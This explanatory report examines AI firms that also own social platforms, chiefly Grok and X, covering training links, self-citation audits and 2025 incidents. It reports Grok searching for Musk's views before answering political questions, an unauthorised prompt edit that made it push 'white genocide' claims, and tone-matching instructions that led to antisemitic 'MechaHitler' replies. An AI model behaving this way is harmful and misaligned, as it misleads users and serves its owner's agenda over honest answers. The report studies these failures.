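# AI developers that own the social platforms their models search and learn from

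## Which AI firms own platforms, and what passes between platform and model

Several companies that build large AI models also own platforms where the public posts. SpaceX owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Google owns the Gemini models and the video site YouTube. Meta, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent also own both models and platforms, as does Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. An integrated firm is a company that controls both an AI model and a platform whose content the model uses.

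When a firm owns both a model and a social platform, posts can shape what the model writes, and the model can select which posts people see and add its own. If the owner favours certain accounts in the feed, those accounts' claims may reappear in the model's answers, where they look like independent evidence. How often that happens depends first on which connections the firm has built between the two.

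### One question on X

Suppose a woman on X sees a post claiming that her city council voted last night to close the main library. She replies, tags Grok's account and asks whether the claim is true. About a minute later, Grok answers publicly under the post.

The post got in front of her through a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in a user's feed. Designs vary, but a common one gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and estimates how likely this user is to react to each. It then combines the estimates into a score:

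score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. The probabilities P come from data about past behaviour. The company sets the weights w, and can decide that one reply counts as much as ten likes or only half a like. Grok already has a part in this step, according to an undated X help page that gives recommendations as an example of a feature Grok powers.

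Her question then goes to Grok as a chatbot. Grok is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a huge set of numbers that are set by training. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text, the training data, and at each position software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training thus lowers the average of −log P(next token | the tokens before it). The −log P value is 0.7 for a token that the model rated at 50 percent and 4.6 for one that it rated at 1 percent, so the parameters change mostly in response to tokens the model rated as unlikely.

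The training data for xAI's Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026, included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The basic training procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, and a model becomes more likely to produce a claim if many posts repeat it. Developers try to correct for this by filtering the data before training and tuning the model afterwards.

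Tuning uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists three kinds for Gemini: instruction data, which are sample requests with good answers; reinforcement learning data, where the model attempts tasks and better attempts earn higher scores; and human-preference data, which record the answers people preferred. A firm with a widely used chatbot collects raw material for all three every day.

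None of it helps with last night's council vote, so Grok needs live search, which fetches posts or web pages while the model answers. X leaves it to Grok whether to search public posts and the web for a given question. Usually, the model writes a search query, ordinary search software runs it, and the results go into the text that the model is continuing. The model's parameters don't change. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the search returns. If six posts repeat the library claim and the council's minutes don't appear in the results, the model has little evidence against the claim. X may also pass the woman's profile, posts and interests to xAI to personalise Grok, so a neighbour who asks the same question could get a different reply.

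People then like Grok's reply, repost it or argue with it. The reply is a public post, so the recommender can spread it and later searches can find it. X reserves the right to share with xAI, for training and tuning, public posts, the engagement they received, and users' conversations with Grok, including Grok's replies. A later version of Grok can therefore be trained on the user's question, Grok's answer and people's reactions to it.

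Users can switch this off in their settings or make their accounts private. But X acknowledges that where Grok powers a feature such as recommendations, it keeps learning from how people use that feature, whatever settings they chose.

Live search can carry a post into an answer within minutes, while training takes weeks at best. xAI collected data for Grok 4.5 until June 2026 and set July 14 as the date for putting the model on the EU market. Google's data for Gemini 3 Pro ends in January 2025, ten months before the model reached that market. A false rumour about a library would probably have died out by the time it reached a model's parameters, but a slow, steady lean in what people post would persist.

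### The links, firm by firm

The library example involves five links between platform and model. The model learns from posts, finds posts by live search, is tuned on reactions and chats, ranks or labels what users see, and posts replies. A sixth link doesn't need the feed. The model can write reference pages that people and other AI systems consult, as Grok does for Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in 2025.

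The most useful documents on the training links exist because of EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content on a standard template. The template has a field for whether data from the provider's other services went into the model, but none for how much.

xAI answers yes to that question, and yes again for chats with Grok. It lists social media posts, images and videos among the training material without naming the sites they came from. X comes up by name in just one place, the answer about opt-outs, where xAI promises not to train on the data of X users who have refused. The natural reading is that it does train on the rest, and X's help page fits that reading.

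Google is vaguer. Its summary gives chats with Gemini Apps as an example of the data it takes from users of its products, but doesn't mention YouTube. A news article in TheWrap, *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*, reported that Google trains both Gemini and Veo 3, a video generator, on YouTube videos, and that creators cannot opt out. YouTube had already described the practice in a blog post, but few people had noticed. Website owners can use a control called Google-Extended to keep their pages from being used to train the Gemini models behind Google's apps. A broadcaster can therefore withhold its website from Gemini but, if TheWrap is right, not its YouTube channel.

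Both firms also train their models on text that earlier models wrote for the purpose. xAI uses Grok to generate it and Google uses the Gemini 3 family. So a developer doesn't need a social platform to pass a model's output to its successors. A platform adds a route that is harder to control, because the model's output arrives mixed with the posts of millions of people who may have read that output.

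| Link | SpaceX (Grok, X) | Google (Gemini, YouTube) | Meta, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft with LinkedIn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on posts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, with no opt-out for creators | Unknown |
| Live search of posts | Yes | Web pages yes; YouTube unknown | Unknown |
| Tuning on reactions and chats | Yes, both | Chats yes; YouTube reactions unknown | Unknown |
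| Model ranks or labels posts | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model posts replies | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model writes reference pages | Yes, Grokipedia | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" in the table counts as neither a yes nor a no, and a firm marked that way may still have commented on the matter. SpaceX is the only company with a yes in every row, so Grok and X are the natural test case, though other firms may turn out to have a yes in every row too. The EU summaries alone will not settle whether they do. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the Dublin research group AIAL, grades these summaries and gave Microsoft's summary for its Phi-4 model a D on one score and an F on the other.

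By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owns no social platform. It can still crawl the web, buy data and learn from its own users' chats. But it has no feed to rank and no public platform where Claude's answers accumulate, so if Claude repeats a slanted post, that post came from someone else's platform. OpenAI is harder to classify. In 2025 it launched Sora, an app with a feed where users share AI-made videos, which gave it at least a small platform. It is also unknown whether Sora still makes OpenAI an integrated firm.

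### How X and xAI became one company

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the next year. He founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of building a "truth seeking" AI (Fortune, 2026), and the company released the first Grok that November. Musk controlled both the model and the platform, but for more than a year they belonged to separate companies.

xAI bought X's parent company on March 28, 2025. "xAI and X's futures are intertwined," Musk said at the time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI on February 2, 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus that it filed on June 3 before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's accounts treat the two purchases as transactions between entities under common control. Neither one, in other words, gave Musk a power over X or Grok that he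 had lacked before. What they changed is that passing posts from X to Grok became an internal matter, where it had once been a dealing between two companies that each had outside investors to answer to.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on the Nasdaq in June 2026. On July 6 xAI took the name SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk said on October 4 that the unit would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence". Musk gave no date for the change, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *马斯克跟AI分手！SpaceXAI又改名了*.

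### What SpaceX told investors about X

In its prospectus, SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products, meaning that X puts Grok in front of people and gives it proprietary access to a real-time stream of approximately 350 million posts a day. SpaceX presents this access as a key advantage over competitors. A prospectus is more reliable on counts and dates than on quality, because a company selling shares has reason to praise its assets but is legally liable for misstating facts about them.

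SpaceX's count of 350 million daily posts includes original posts, replies, reposts, quotes and shared media, as well as the interactions and generated material that Grok provides to users. SpaceX says the total may also include AI-written posts and AI-managed accounts. Grok or other AI systems therefore produced an unknown share of the material that informs Grok. Social Media Today (2026) compared the count with one that X gave in 2023, which was 500 million posts a day, made up of 100 million original posts, 100 million replies and 300 million quotes and reposts. If the proportions have held, today's 350 million would contain about 70 million original posts, but this is a rough guess because SpaceX gives no breakdown and the two counts may not cover the same things.

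The 550 million monthly users in SpaceX's filing include everyone who used either X or Grok in a 30-day period, though Social Media Today attributed the whole figure to X. SpaceX tries not to count anyone twice. About 117 million of these users, or 21 percent, used Grok's AI features, so most people on X in a given month probably never asked Grok a question. Grok's influence on them, if it has any, has to come through the feed or through replies it wrote to someone else.

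SpaceX tells investors that access to X improves Grok's "truth-seeking" because it grounds answers in current knowledge and "diverse viewpoints". The claim about current knowledge is plausible for breaking news, where an eyewitness may post an hour before a newspaper publishes. The claim about diverse viewpoints depends on the posts Grok retrieves being a fair sample of what people think, or at least of what they post, and SpaceX owns the search and ranking software that picks those posts. The prospectus also describes a loop that SpaceX regards as wholly good, in which more use brings more training data, the data improves the model, and the better model brings more use. The same loop would also feed a bias back into the model.

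Musk has the power to set all this because he holds most of the votes in SpaceX. The company has two classes of ordinary shares, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares as of October 15, 2026, so Class B made up 39 percent of the shares and carried 87 percent of the votes. The prospectus put Musk's voting power after the share sale at 82.4 percent, or 82.3 percent if the underwriting banks took up an option to buy more shares. His Class B shares alone let him elect a majority of the board. SpaceX also planned to use the exemptions from certain governance rules that Nasdaq allows a "controlled company", one in which a single holder has most of the votes. The other shareholders have less than a fifth of the votes, too few to overrule Musk on how X ranks posts or what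 Grok learns from them.

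## How a model chooses sources, and how often it cites its owner's platform

When Grok answers a question with a list of links, many of them lead to X. SpaceX may have tilted the search toward X, X may have had the best information, or other companies' systems may be unable to read X. Self-citation is when an AI system uses content from its owner's platform, or content it wrote itself, as a source. Self-citations are fairly easy to count, but a high count is harder to explain because ownership can affect every step between the question and the citation.

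### From question to citation

A model with live search first decides whether to search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models with search switched on. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini searched for 50.3 percent of them, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash returned search data for 88.2 percent. Perplexity's Sonar searched for all of them because it cannot skip the search. When GPT-5.4-mini didn't search, it still wrote full answers, which averaged more than 1,300 characters and cited no sources. A platform can influence such answers through the training data, but counting citations won't detect that influence.

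A model needs a tool to search, and the firm that built the model usually chooses its tools. Gemini uses Google Search. Grok can search the web and public posts on X, and has searched X for Musk's own views. Ownership probably matters most in the choice of tools, since a search of X returns only X posts. An outside developer can connect its model to a general web search, but it needs X's permission for the same direct access to posts.

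The tool can only return pages it has collected in its index. Website owners partly control what it collects through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (the programs that fetch pages for search engines and AI firms) which parts of a site to leave alone. A platform's owner can use this file to turn away rivals' crawlers while keeping full access for itself.

Ranking software then puts the results in order. An owner can add a bonus for its own platform, which outsiders would struggle to detect. It can also use signals that rivals lack, such as how long people watched a video, and these might favour the platform for good reasons. Ordinary search rankings are not much help in predicting the order. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that what AI engines retrieve is not a proxy for classic search rankings.

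Finally, the model cites only some of the results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in real conversations, Claude cited 19.9 percent of the results its searches returned, ChatGPT 13.3 percent and Grok 1.8 percent. When the researchers ran Grok-4.3 themselves, it cited 25.5 percent. Testing a model through an API may therefore be a poor guide to how the app that most people use behaves. The difference is even starker in *Sources of Truth*, where GPT-5.4-mini cited 31 different websites in the whole audit, while the ChatGPT app cited 641 in English alone.

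Citations are also a poor record of what influenced an answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a complete trace of what a system retrieved. An answer can also cite sources that don't support its main claim. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google AI answer that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. Only one of the several sources listed said Paul had won, and it was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A citation count would give that post the same weight as the others.

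### Google, YouTube and Baidu

Grossman and colleagues compared the sources that three Google products return. On December 7 and 8, 2025, they put 11,500 queries to ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced. The queries included real searches, shopping questions and debate topics. The researchers compared sources for the 7,439 queries for which all three products returned them.

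They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of different sources in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. AI Overviews and ordinary Search scored 0.18 on average, and Gemini and ordinary Search scored 0.16. AI Overviews and Gemini scored 0.11, even though a light version of Gemini writes the Overviews. Random variation accounts for some of the differences between lists, but not most of them. When the researchers ran a sample of queries twice under the same conditions, the two runs scored 0.78 for Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

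AI Overviews returned Google's own sites, google.com and youtube.com, for a larger share of queries than ordinary Search did. Gemini also returned YouTube more often than Search did, but by a smaller margin. All of these differences were statistically significant. YouTube's gains were unusual, since most of the other big websites with large changes in share had declines.

I would not draw strong conclusions from the comparison alone, because its baseline, ordinary Search, is also a Google product.

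The study understates how much the AI products favour YouTube if Search already favours it, but overstates this if Search shows many videos in a separate box that the count left out.

Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, studied medical questions and also covered Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine. They translated the ten most-searched queries on each of 12 topics, among them cancer, abortion and acupuncture, into local languages and ran them on Google for 11 countries and on Baidu for China. They collected 1,920 results with 11,944 citations. In the United States, Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, including the Mayo Clinic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization.

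The top source on Baidu was Bohe, an independent medical site. Baidu's encyclopedia, Baike, was second, and other Baidu services, including the publishing platform Baijiahao and Baidu Health, were lower in the top ten. Only 120 of the 1,920 queries went to Baidu, so this ranking of sources is less reliable than the one for Google.

Zha and Chang conclude that both firms steer people towards their own platforms. Google owns YouTube, but the channels it cited most belonged to American hospital systems: Mass General Brigham with 53 citations, Temple Health with 48 and UC Davis Health with 37. The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel, had 20. Google hosts a hospital's video and can sell advertising around it, but the hospital decides what the doctor says. Citing YouTube can therefore benefit Google commercially even when the video doesn't express Google's opinions.

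Zha and Chang also think AI Overviews favour the owner's platform more than ordinary search does, but they offer an impression of typical results rather than a count. Grossman and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on this question.

A third study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews with 61,212 citations. YouTube was again the most cited, with 5.49 percent, but Facebook and Instagram, which belong to Google's competitor Meta, together had 7.3 percent. Platforms where users post, including YouTube, received 14.2 percent of the citations in AI Overviews, compared with 49.9 percent of the links on the first page of ordinary results.

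On these searches, user posts made up a much smaller share of the sources in Google's AI answers than of the links below them. This suggests that the AI answers don't favor social content in general, though the combined figure could hide a larger share for YouTube if the other platforms' share fell by more. The mix of topics also matters, because about half of the searches concerned sport.

### Grok's citations of X, and the trouble with vendor counts

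Companies that sell marketing tools publish much larger counts than academics do, but these are useful mainly as leads. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) compared two commercial platforms' estimates of visits to the same new web pages and found that they differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27.1. The estimates were of traffic rather than citations, but the gap is a reason to be wary of relying on a single vendor's numbers.

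ElBermawy (2026), in *To Win AI Search, You Must Dominate Social [Study]*, reports that Grok made 99.75 percent of the citations to X (50,711 of 50,839) in a dataset of 6.1 million citations. Goodie, a firm that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, published the study and collected the citations from ten AI products between August and mid-December 2025.

This figure is the share of X's citations that came from Grok, so it doesn't measure how much Grok relies on X. The share of Grok's citations that went to X follows from two other figures that ElBermawy gives. Social platforms received 14.5 percent of Grok's citations, and X received 87.4 percent of those, so about 12.7 percent of Grok's citations, or one in eight, went to X.

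Even that figure needs checking, because X's share of all social citations in Goodie's data jumped from 0.1 percent in September to 29.9 percent in October. A jump that sudden may reflect a change in what Goodie tracked more than a change in Grok.

This kind of concentration also occurs when a model's developer doesn't own the platform. Google owns neither Instagram nor LinkedIn, but its AI Overviews made 2,324 of the 2,348 citations of Instagram in the same data. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), AI Overviews made 23,097 of the 23,908 citations of third-party pages on LinkedIn, and Gemini made none.

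An academic dataset gives firmer evidence that Grok relies on X. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, includes 8,242 in which Grok gave sources. In these, Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, the next most cited source, 12,507 times. In a similar number of conversations, Perplexity, from an AI search company that owns no social network, cited Wikipedia most often (2,919 times), followed by Reddit (1,642 times).

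Grok conversations that cite sources refer to X almost five times on average. Yet a typical Grok conversation cites fewer than five sources of any kind, so a minority of conversations with very long source lists must supply much of the total. People who use Grok may also ask more questions about events on X. Grokipedia also cites X about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia does, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025).

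### Why a model might cite its owner

Regulators worry that a model may cite its owner's platform because of self-preferencing, in which a firm treats its own services better than rivals' services of equal merit. This is difficult to prove from the outside because the platform may be the better source. YouTube has a huge stock of repair guides, lectures and medical talks, and X often has the earliest account of a breaking story.

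One way to test for merit is to compare systems with different owners. ElBermawy's figures imply that YouTube gets about 1.8 percent of Gemini's citations and 1.9 percent of Perplexity's, which gives no sign that Gemini favors YouTube. Pagadala's figures are consistent with this. In one vendor's index for October 2026, video and community sites took a median of 21.3 percent of citations on Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, and 2.1 percent on the other products, including Gemini. Google owns Gemini too, so ownership alone cannot explain the gap, and the design of each product must play a part.

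A platform can also engage in foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of something they need to compete, such as the platform's data. If X lets Grok read everything but offers other AI systems access only on terms their developers reject, Grok will make nearly all the citations of X, even if its ranking is fair. Foreclosure may harm competition as much as a biased ranking does, but the remedy would be different.

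Publishers can produce the same pattern by refusing access, without any action by the platform's owner. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and Nature. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. All of these sites block Google-Extended, a control that covers Gemini's citations as well as its training. Google doesn't need an outside publisher's permission to use YouTube, so YouTube's share of citations rises as other sites block Gemini.

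AI Overviews are not subject to that control, but they too were less likely than ordinary Search to cite sites that use it. Grossman and colleagues call this surprising, and the cause is unclear.

Perplexity's social citations shifted quickly after Reddit sued it in October 2025, alleging that it had scraped posts without permission. In ElBermawy's data, Reddit's share of those citations fell from 19.5 to 2.7 percent, and YouTube's rose from 52 to 95 percent. The dispute made Perplexity far more dependent on YouTube, even though YouTube's owner, Google, was not involved.

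The reported blocklist in Muse raises the same problem. Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta announced on September 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). According to reports in October, developers found that Muse agents block some large traditional news outlets, including the BBC. Meta may want to keep people away from competing news sources, or it may be respecting publishers' refusals or avoiding lawsuits. The BBC blocks Google's AI crawler, and Meta tells website owners that they can use robots.txt to state their preferences about its own crawlers. Muse runs on machines in Meta's cloud, so its visits may look much like a crawler's to a publisher.

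Comparing the full blocklist with each outlet's robots.txt file would help to decide between these explanations. If Muse blocks outlets that allow Meta's crawlers, outlets' refusal to be crawled cannot be the whole explanation. Without that comparison, the blocklist is not good evidence of self-preferencing.

### Measuring excess self-citation

A raw count mixes all four explanations together. A better measure subtracts what an outsider would do:

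excess self-citation = s(owner) − s(outside)

Here s(owner) is the percentage of citations in the owner's model's answers that go to the owner's platform, and s(outside) is the same percentage for a comparable outside system. To be comparable, the two systems must be tested with the same questions on the same dates, do a similar amount of searching and, most importantly, have the same access to the platform.

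Suppose an owner's model makes 100 citations, 12 of them to the owner's platform. An outside system with full access to the platform answers the same questions and also makes 100 citations, 8 of them to the platform. The excess is 4 percentage points. The table shows what happens to this excess when access changes but neither system's preferences do, assuming that a system does not replace the citations it loses.

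| Situation | Owner's model | Outside system | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both systems have full access | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| The platform lets the outsider reach a quarter of its posts | 12% | 2.1% | 9.9 points |
| The platform blocks the outsider completely | 12% | 0% | 12 points |
| Publishers behind 20 citations refuse the owner's model only | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Publishers behind 20 citations refuse both systems | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

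If the outside system is completely blocked from the platform, the excess triples from 4 to 12 points, although the owner's model behaves as before. The excess then equals the share for the owner's model, so comparing it with the outside system adds no information. Refusals by publishers distort the excess less. When publishers refuse both systems equally, it rises from 4 to 5 points, but the ratio between the two shares stays at 1.5, so the ratio is worth reporting too.

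X seems to block other developers' products almost completely. In ElBermawy's data, the nine products other than Grok made only 128 citations of X in total, so Grok's excess over them is roughly its whole 12.7 percent. Favouritism could account for anything from none to all of that excess. The comparison is more informative for YouTube, where Gemini's excess over Perplexity is about zero and that of AI Overviews is about 0.4 points. Google's products make 82 percent of all YouTube citations in the same dataset, but that share reflects how many citations those products make overall. Perplexity is an imperfect baseline, though, because its break with Reddit increased its own use of YouTube.

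An experiment could remove the access problem by giving several models the same list of search results, some from the owner's platform, and recording which ones each model cites. This would isolate favouritism in choosing what to cite, but it could not detect bias in the choice of tool, the index or the ranking.

### The earlier fight over search engines

Economists and lawyers had a similar argument about search engines. *Measuring Bias in "Organic" Web Search* (Benjamin Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood, 2011) compared the results of several engines for 32 search terms. Google linked to Google's services more than three times as often as the other engines did. This is equivalent to measuring excess self-citation as a ratio, with rival engines as the outside systems.

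Joshua Wright, a law professor and economist, replied later that year in *Defining and Measuring Search Bias*. He objected that 32 hand-picked terms could not represent search in general, and added a random sample of 1,000 queries. In that larger sample, Google seldom favoured its own content, and Bing favoured Microsoft's content more often. Wright also argued that a difference between engines is not evidence of harm, because someone who searches on Google may want a Google map, and engines compete partly by making different choices.

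Wright correctly argued that a gap between two search engines does not show which one serves people better. But his argument does not show that Google was neutral, because a firm can favour itself in the few most profitable categories and still look neutral on average. Firms also differed in how often they linked to their own properties. Zha and Chang cite a 2014 study by Min Jiang in which 32 percent of Baidu's results led to Baidu's own properties, compared with 8 percent for Google.

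The European Commission brought a case in one of the valuable categories, price comparison. In 2017 it fined Google 2.42 billion euros for displaying its own shopping service prominently while demoting rival comparison sites, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission had evidence that the algorithms that pushed rivals down the page did not apply to Google's own service, which nobody could have established by counting results from outside. An investigator who could inspect Grok's or Gemini's ranking rules could likewise settle many of the questions that citation audits leave open.

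Buying a platform need not make a firm more biased towards it, as Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor showed in *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (2014). In their model, a search engine sends users to publishers and also competes with those publishers for advertisers. Even without owning a publisher, the engine has a reason to steer users away from sites with many ads, because those ads compete with its own. Owning a publisher gives it a reason to send users there. But ownership also makes each user worth more to the firm, and people use a search engine less when its results are poor, so the firm has more reason to keep its results good.

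A simplified version shows how the two effects compete. Let b be the amount of bias, N(b) the number of users, which falls as bias grows, and m(b) the profit per user. The firm chooses b to maximise N(b) × m(b), which leads to the condition

m′(b) / m(b) = −N′(b) / N(b)

The left side is the percentage gain in profit per user from slightly more bias, and the right side is the percentage of users lost. Integration increases bias only if it raises the left side. Suppose a search firm earns $1 per user, and slightly more bias towards a site would add 10 cents, a gain of 10 percent. After buying the site, the firm earns $1.50 per user. If the same bias now adds 12 cents, the gain is only 8 percent, and the firm will bias its results less than before. If it adds 30 cents, the gain is 20 percent, and the firm will bias them more.

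For chatbots, the result depends on whether users notice poor sources and leave. Users can usually tell when a recipe is bad, but they often can't tell when an answer about a distant war is, so bias on that subject drives few of them away. De Cornière and Taylor also assume that the firm seeks profit, so their result does not cover an owner who would give up some profit to spread his own views.

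## How X posts and Musk's views have entered Grok's answers

Four incidents from 2025 partly show how a particular post, or one of Musk's opinions, gets into an answer, which citation counts do not show. They are informative because xAI explained them publicly and outsiders could check parts of its explanations. The incidents had different causes, so a fix for one did little for the others.

Grok's system prompt, the instructions that its developer places before every conversation, has played a large part in how X posts and Musk's views have entered its answers. The prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so an edit takes effect at once, without retraining. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no similar disclosure by OpenAI or Google for their leading systems.

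### The prompt change of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt for the bot that replies when people tag Grok on X. Grok's answers to unrelated questions then began to mention "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans face a campaign of extermination. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the usual review, Neowin (2025) reported. The company promised tighter controls but did not name the person responsible.

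The subject of these replies came from Grok's prompt, not from the X users it was answering, so one person with access to the prompt could put a political claim under thousands of strangers' posts. Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that xAI never released the altered prompt, so its exact wording remains unknown.

An earlier edit had protected Musk more directly. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a February 2025 statement by Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, about a prompt change aimed at sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. If both accounts are right, xAI let one employee change what Grok told the public about politics twice in four months.

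### Replies that copied the thread

At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that Grok's reply bot depended on, and the update brought back some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, wrote antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then switched the bot off.

xAI blamed three instructions for Grok's behavior, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One encouraged Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another required it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third required it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI's engineers identified the instructions by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which removal makes the fault go away.

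The finding fits how a reply bot works. The model's input includes the posts in the thread, just before its reply begins, so an instruction to match their tone makes a hateful reply to a hateful thread more probable. xAI acknowledged that the bot had prioritized consistency with earlier posts over refusing "unsavory requests". xAI's instructions therefore determined how closely Grok followed the hatred in users' posts.

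Outsiders could not fully check this account. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The published prompts were therefore incomplete, even though xAI was then offering them as proof of openness. Another possible cause was a line in a prompt xAI published in early July, which encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI removed that line from Grok 3's prompt after the scandal, although it blamed other lines in its explanation.

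On July 9, Musk said the bot was "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, after several hours of trying to fix it through the system prompt, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the trained model that receives the prompt. Both explanations can be true, since a model can learn to produce hateful text in training and a prompt can then make it likely to do so.

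### How Grok 4 came to look up Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and within two days people noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. It replied "Israel". By Howard's count, which appears in MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk. Gizmodo broke the 64 sources down into 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages. About 25 of the web pages must then have concerned Musk too, so his views arrived partly through other people's reports of them.

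The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, repeated the question and published the whole trace:

1. Grok classed the question as controversial. Its displayed reasoning noted that it had no personal opinions but could search.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
4. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. The reasoning described Musk's views as useful context "given his influence".
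5. Grok answered "Israel".

Step 3 narrowed the evidence the most. A search limited to Musk's account cannot return anyone else's posts, so even a fair ranking system could not have balanced the results. Here the slant, a consistent lean in the choice and framing of facts, began with the query the model wrote.

Small changes in wording altered the outcome. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran three web searches and two X searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides. The answer also varied by chance. When another user ran the original question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements, found none on X, searched the web instead and answered "Palestine". In both runs that gave a one-word answer, Grok had searched for house voices, meaning the accounts of the owner, the firm and its products, and others that the firm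 favours.

The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the pattern also appeared with questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not with one about the best type of mango.

Heise's *Controversial topics* cautions that a model's displayed reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. There is stronger evidence for the searches, because the trace lists what they returned. It is less certain that Musk's posts changed the answer. To establish that, someone would have to run the question many times, with and without his posts in the results.

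### Why a model can defer to its owner without an instruction

Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, which counts against the obvious explanation, that Grok had a hidden instruction to follow him. For controversial questions, the system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all parties.

Willison guessed that Grok "knows" xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so searches for his views when someone asks for its opinion. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, similarly suggested in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* that Grok took "you" to mean xAI's leadership. On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when asked what it thinks, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so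 that it could align itself with the company.

Grok can turn to Musk's views without anyone instructing it to. The question assumes that Grok has a side, and requiring a one-word answer prevents it from explaining that it has none. A model trained to search when it lacks an answer will look for something it can use as one. The first line of Grok's prompt identifies it as xAI's product, and its training data link xAI with Musk. He also posts constantly about politics on X, which Grok can search by account, so his opinions are easier to find and defer to than those of a less outspoken owner.

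The chance that Musk's view decides an answer is roughly a product:

P(Musk's view decides) = P(Grok treats the question as about its own opinion) × P(it then consults Musk) × P(it then follows him)

If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36. Replacing "you" with "one" lowers the first factor. A rule against consulting Musk lowers the second, and if that factor drops to 0.1, the product falls to about 0.07. Neither change affects the third factor, which matters whenever his posts turn up for some other reason.

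xAI added such a rule in July. Answers had to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The company did not regard this as a complete cure. In a note on the prompt change it wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reported. A model's independent analysis still comes from its training, and if the training data carry a lean towards Musk's opinions, Grok can reproduce it without searching for him at all.

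### Grok's search for its own surname

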